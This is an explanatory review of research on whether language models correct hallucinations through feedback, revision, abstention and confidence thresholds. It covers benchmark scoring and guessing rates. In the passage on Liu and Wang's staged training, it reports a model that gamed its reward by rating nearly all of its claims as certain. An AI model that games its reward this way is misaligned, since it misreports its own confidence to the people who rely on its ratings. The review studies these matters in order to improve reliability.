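Accurate feedback does not always lead to a correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under unusually favourable conditions in *Feedback Friction*. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the mistake using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the answer in the feedback, and the model then tried again, up to ten times. Because the system retried only wrong answers, accuracy could not fall.

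The researchers estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it fully used all the sound feedback. Every model they tested levelled off below that estimate, usually after improving rapidly in the first two to four rounds. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15–25% short. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

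Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on the competition problems with detailed comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But when o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to a failure to use clear feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

Jiang and colleagues tried to find out why models resist feedback, but could not. Resistance did not depend on the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how well known the subject was, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the model generate 25 new answers and discard any it had already tried raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target.

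The masked answers make these results hard to interpret for factual questions, because in some cases models that seem to resist correction may not know a fact that a search result would have stated. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. A small model improved more, from 26% to 53%.

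Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, found the opposite pattern. They had four models complete medical tasks and explain their reasoning. Another model, Gemma 4, split the explanations into claims and flagged the errors. Each model then repeated the tasks with a list of its own flagged claims and, for exam questions, the reference passages that contradicted them. The table shows the share of claims with each kind of error before and after.

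| | Contradicted by medical references | Neither confirmed nor refuted by them | In conflict with the patient's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini cut factual contradictions by 53%. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, showed no measurable improvement, and all its changes were small enough to be noise.

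The two studies may disagree because they counted different things. The user-feedback study measured whether the reported problem was gone, whereas Jang and colleagues counted every error in the new text, including new ones. Llama removed most of the internal contradictions it was shown. On questions about patients' discharge notes, it reduced 17 flagged contradictions to 6, but it introduced 19 new ones in answers it was rewriting for other reasons and ended with 25.

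The clinical experiment did not include a second attempt without the list of errors. When answers are selected because they contain errors, new attempts tend to contain fewer, so GPT-5.4-mini's gain may partly reflect this selection. Llama had the same advantage but did not improve. The labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 64% of a sample of factual judgements.

### Other models as critics

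Feedback can also come from other models working on the same task. Jang and colleagues compared a single copy of each model to three kinds of teams made up of copies of that model: a panel of specialists with a moderator, a debate, and a hierarchy in which some copies refined the proposals of others. None of the teams could search for evidence.

Teams scored higher than the single model on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination changed measurably in only 12 comparisons, falling in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rising in eight, spread across the other three models. A team can therefore choose the right answer more often and still give more false reasons for it. With DeepSeek, the panel lowered the share of claims that a reference could refute from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that no reference could settle from 14.7% to 17.4%.

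Replacing one model with a better one made a much larger difference than increasing the number of proposers, debaters or specialists from three to seven, which had almost no effect. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from proposals by Llama-3.2-3B, the share of contradicted claims on exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so Llama's proposals did not improve its accuracy on this measure.

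## Putting a false claim right, removing it or declining to answer

A model that never learned that Odile Verstraken studied mosses could retrieve that fact with a search engine. Without one, it can still avoid a falsehood by leaving out her field, withdrawing a claim it has already made, or answering "I don't know". According to a common argument, self-correction without outside help can achieve no more than this.

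### The argument from missing knowledge

The argument is that models hallucinate where they lack the knowledge to answer correctly, and that revision without outside information adds no knowledge. Such revision could then turn a hallucination into a true claim only by a lucky guess.

The second premise is nearly right. Revision adds no facts to a model's weights, but the extra computation can let the model derive one fact from others or recall something it missed the first time. This helps only if the weights already contain the relevant facts, so the argument depends mainly on the first premise.

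A model can give a false answer even when it has the information it needs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D. Part of the difficulty is that the word reaches the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight letters. Models also get facts wrong that they have learned, as in the snowballing and Chain-of-Verification experiments, and a second pass can then bring out a true answer.

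The premise also does not cover falsehoods that a model has learned well from its training data. Revision and abstention are unlikely to remove these, because there is no sign that the model is guessing.

The argument is nearly sound for facts that the model never learned, because the model cannot supply the true claim. But it may still be able to withdraw the false one. It can retract "marine biologist" without knowing that Verstraken was a botanist, as long as it has a sign that its answer was a guess, such as disagreement among repeated answers.

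### Sorting statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the first premise for base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to become chatbots. The proof connects writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and erroneous ones.

Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. A sorting test takes half of its examples from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half at random from $E$. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as rejected otherwise. If $err_{sort}$ is the share of examples sorted wrongly and $err$ is the probability that the model writes an error, then

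$$err \ge 2\,err_{sort} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability in the training text.

Every error that the sorter accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so a model that accepts many errors also writes them often. Rejected valid statements lead to errors less directly. The training text gives them some total probability, and the model must give all rejected statements the same total to within $\delta$. The valid ones can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of example makes up half of the test.

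A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. If the sorter is wrong on 10% of the test, the model's rate of wrong dates is at least 19.5% minus $\delta$. Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its fit to the text just by rescaling its probabilities.

The paper also gives a way to estimate the error rate for facts with no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If many birthdays appear in a single obituary and nowhere else, many others probably don't appear at all.

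This bound holds for any algorithm that learns from the same examples. A model that revises its own answers is such an algorithm, so the theorem supports the missing-knowledge argument for arbitrary facts. Abstaining can avoid these errors, because a model that answers "I don't know" far more often than its training text does has a large $\delta$, which lowers or removes the guaranteed minimum of errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

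### When guessing pays

Further training could teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a blank score 0, any guess that might be right is a better bet than a blank, even a guess at a birthday, which has one chance in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will get one that guesses.

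Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A blank still scores 0. For a model that has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not match its own formula.) Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about Verstraken's profession. Answering is worth 0.6 points if errors are free and 0.2 at a threshold of 50%, but it costs 0.6 points at 75% and 3 points at 90%.

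The threshold also determines how many true answers are withheld. For example, a model answering 100 questions might have a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 70% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the remaining 30.

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
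| Only above 50% confidence | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| Only above 75% confidence | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Declining the hopeless questions removes 24 wrong answers and loses 6 right ones. Also declining the 70% questions removes only 9 more wrong answers and loses 21 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, and a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that no test can set a penalty that suits every use. They argue that an explicit threshold at least lets one model do well across all uses, because the model can adjust how cautious it is. They also want thresholds in the main tests that developers compete on, since they expect a few extra hallucination tests to have little influence.

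### Objections

The rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a set of answers, but only 70% of them are right. At a threshold of 90%, it will give all of them and lose an average of 2 points per answer.

Another objection is that the database example avoids hallucination by answering almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucination, but only by giving up breadth, and someone who says that hallucination is inevitable may mean that it is inevitable in a useful model.

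Penalties for errors may also be unsuitable for some tasks. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that ordinary grading encourages models to make up facts, but points out that in programming an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. A user can run a doubtful program and see what happens, but would get no such warning from a made-up date.

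The claim that test scores perpetuate hallucination is based on the arithmetic of scoring and a survey of tests, neither of which shows how much guessing would stop if the scoring changed. Training experiments suggest that rewards matter a great deal. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with full reward for admitting ignorance, it declined 55% of the questions in PopQA. But unlike training rewards, which change a model directly, published tests affect it only through developers' choices.

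### Filtering long answers by confidence

"I don't know" suits a question with one answer. A biography mixes facts that the model has learned with guesses, so refusing to write it loses the facts along with the guesses. Two methods from 2026 apply the threshold to each part of an answer rather than to the whole answer.

Luo and colleagues call their method calibration-aware generation. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and keeps only what the reliable steps support. The researchers justify this with the same calculation as above. If including a true step gains $u_1$ and including a false one loses $u_2$, the model should include a step only when its chance of being true is at least $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$. This threshold equals $t$ when $u_1=1$ and $u_2=t/(1-t)$.

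The researchers compared the method with training that teaches a model to withhold whole answers. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over five tests of long answers. For the last row, they also trained the model to match a larger one that had learned the same method.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| Declining whole answers | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| Keeping reliable steps | 70.8% | 73.1% |
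| Keeping reliable steps, with a larger model as teacher | 69.7% | 76.8% |

Declining whole answers reduced recall by more than half. Precision fell too, probably because a refusal contains no claims and so counts as zero. Filtering by steps did much better, losing 6.4 points of recall, or 2.7 points with the larger teacher.

Because the recall measure is capped, as noted earlier, it understates the loss of true content. If the number of claims fell in proportion to answer length, the average answer lost more than half of its true claims. On biographies, where many answers fall short of the cap, the published averages imply that the method removed roughly half of the false claims and a ninth of the true ones. Both estimates are rough, and only a direct count of true claims before and after applying the method would show the actual loss.

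In the same experiments, retrieved documents helped much more than training did. On biographies, training alone raised the score that combines precision and recall from 39.9 to 49.7. Retrieved documents without this training raised it to 84.4, and the two together raised it to 86.5.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system keeps the claims rated 0.8 or higher and writes the answer from them, with the ratings attached. Training happens in stages:

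1. The model learns the format from examples and from rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to its reasoning.
2. It learns to rate claims through DPO, the training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same claims, but the better one has confidence ratings that fit the evidence.
3. It learns to choose claims through reinforcement learning. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

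The researchers trained the last two stages separately because training them together failed. The model made more true claims, and its easiest way to earn more reward was then to rate nearly everything as certain. About 95% of its ratings ended up above 0.9.

With Llama-3.1-8B, precision on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The 39.9% gain reported in the abstract is the relative improvement over a rival method that scored 47.1%. That comparison is not exact, because Liu and Wang took the rival's score from the rival's paper and checked the claims their own model had listed, whereas VeriScore normally extracts claims from the finished text.

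Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which raised precision from 49.2% to 64.7%; the third added only 1.2 points. Since the second stage trains the model to rate claims rather than find better ones, the gain probably came mainly from dropping claims the model had learned to rate low. The ratings were still far from reliable. On biographies, the model rated a true claim above a false one about two-thirds of the time, slightly less often than when the researchers used the original model's token probabilities as ratings.

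Liu and Wang give no figure for the true facts that these biographies lost. They measured recall on a different set of questions and published it as a curve, which they describe as competitive with the original model. As expected, a higher confidence threshold on that curve gives better precision and lower recall. Without counts of corrected and deleted claims, the rise in precision cannot show that the model learned to replace false claims with true ones. Earlier methods also tended towards removal. Chain-of-Verification dropped some true facts along with the false ones, and RLFR retracted more of the false claims it caught than it corrected.

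A model can also make a doubtful claim less specific. One of Liu and Wang's training examples concerns the strike that led to the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It rates "two demonstrators were killed" at 0.4 and "several demonstrators were killed" at 0.95, so the final answer uses the vaguer version. This keeps some true information that would be lost if the claim were deleted. But a checker that counts each version as one claim will record a full correction, even though the new version gives the reader less detail.

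### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience test shows how differently current models behave when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers subjects such as law, health, business and software, and defines its hallucination rate as

$$h=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the guessing rate introduced at the start. The page also gives a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Scoring this way amounts to setting a confidence threshold of 50%.

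In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis's posts on new models reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

These rates say nothing about how much a model knows. A program that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier snapshot from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was nowhere near the top for accuracy. If a model's net score is $S$ and its guessing rate is $h$, the share of questions it gets right is

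$$A=\frac{S+h}{1+h}.$$

Carbon's net score is 54 and that of Opus 5.5 is 48, which gives these approximate results:

| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than Carbon but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon guesses even less, but its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

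A model can have a lower guessing rate without being less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October, so the increase does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become less cautious.

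Models improved quickly over the year. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. Carbon scored its 54 on a revised set of questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed those that had become too easy.

At least one prominent ranking now penalises guesses, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its main index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and declines the others. These weights imply that one more guess would raise its index only if the guess had at least a 77% chance of being right. If the model answered only a tenth of the rest wrongly, the break-even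 point would be 59%. The penalty therefore depends on the model's other answers, whereas Kalai and colleagues proposed a fixed, stated threshold.

Rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2% and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The 51% from Artificial Analysis is also for Astra, but it comes from difficult questions and leaves out every question the model answered correctly.

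### Effects on creative work

A model that avoids doubtful claims might also avoid unusual ideas. Banerjee and colleagues tested three methods of reducing hallucination on programming and story writing, and found that only DoLa reduced creativity, though they had expected such methods to do so in general. Chain-of-Verification tended to increase the variety of the models' output, and retrieving documents made little difference.

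For programs, the researchers measured the share of techniques in a solution that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. Chain-of-Verification raised this share by up to 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and by 2–4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, while the change for Mistral 7B ranged from −3% to +2%. It also raised the variety of wording in stories by about 5–8% for two Llama models and 2% for Mistral. Retrieval, which they tested only on programs, changed the results by between −5% and +3%. None of the three methods had much effect on whether the models produced correct programs or coherent stories that met the requirements.

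Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification questions prompt a model to consider alternatives before it settles on an answer. That is possible, but any second draft might add variety, with or without such questions. The programming measure also gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program does not work, so some of the extra originality could be mistakes. The retrieved documents were mostly tutorials that did not match the problems well, so the small effect of retrieval is hard to generalise.

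These results do not show whether abstention makes a model less creative, because none of the three methods trains a model to decline. Such training could plausibly do more harm to fiction and brainstorming, where a model has to write things it has no reason to believe. A developer could limit the harm by applying the confidence threshold only to claims the model presents as fact.
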